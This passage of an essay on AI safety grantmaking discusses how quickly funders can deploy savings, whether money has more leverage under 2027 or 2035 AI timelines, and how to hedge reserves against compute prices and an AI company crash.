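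Funders also need to be able to spend their savings quickly once the window opens. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirm the $160 million grant. That was fast for a grant of that size, but it would be more than a third of a four-month window. A funder could agree in advance on which teams would get the money and what evidence it would need to see before paying them, then test the arrangement now by spending a little through it.

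### Where money does the most good

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether resources do the most good if AI comes soon, especially for funders. People who expect AI soon often conclude that they do, because fewer people will have prepared. The paper uses "leverage" to mean how much good someone can do if AI arrives at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that is. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

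Forethought thinks people who can do useful research or policy work immediately probably have the most leverage over the risk of an AI takeover in the 2027 case, while money probably has more in the 2035 case. Too little time would remain before 2027 to train researchers and start organisations that could use tens of billions of dollars. A later arrival probably also means a slower takeoff, which would give funders longer to hire AIs as researchers while people can still control them. Funders could then hire many equally skilled AI workers without searching for each one.

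Savings would also have longer to grow. Forethought says the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If savings grew at that rate for eight years, they would increase roughly two- to sixfold. But governments and other donors would also have more time to act, leaving fewer neglected opportunities.

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Forethought estimates that the future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a rushed takeoff makes it more likely that a few people seize power. A grant that reduces takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as one that reduces it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. These are rough judgements about politics decades ahead, and Forethought presents them as tentative.

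The relative probability of the two cases can still reverse the conclusion. If a funder thinks the 2027 case is three times as likely as the 2035 case, saving for 2035 is better only if money would have more than three times as much leverage then. The argument supports keeping a reserve more strongly than it supports holding back grants that would do a lot of good now, particularly as people trained with those grants could direct AI researchers later.

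### How to hold a reserve

Cotra suggested investing part of a foundation's savings in companies such as Nvidia, so that the savings would grow if demand for AI drove up the price of compute. A funder could also own chips and rent them out until it needed them. Either approach would protect the funder against high compute prices, but it would still need access to good models.

Many safety donors already depend on AI companies for their wealth, so a crash in those companies could shrink safety funding. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent said that Claude had put the chance at 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That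 may be true of money for AI labour, but human researchers would still need salaries, possibly for many more years.

The field has lost a large share of its expected funding in a crash before. Cook and Corlouer based their estimate of available money on about $32 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after they published, and hundreds of people were left unsure whether they would receive the grants its foundation had promised them. A funder could therefore keep the money for AI labour in AI shares, but hold several years of its researchers' salaries in assets that would hold their value in a crash.
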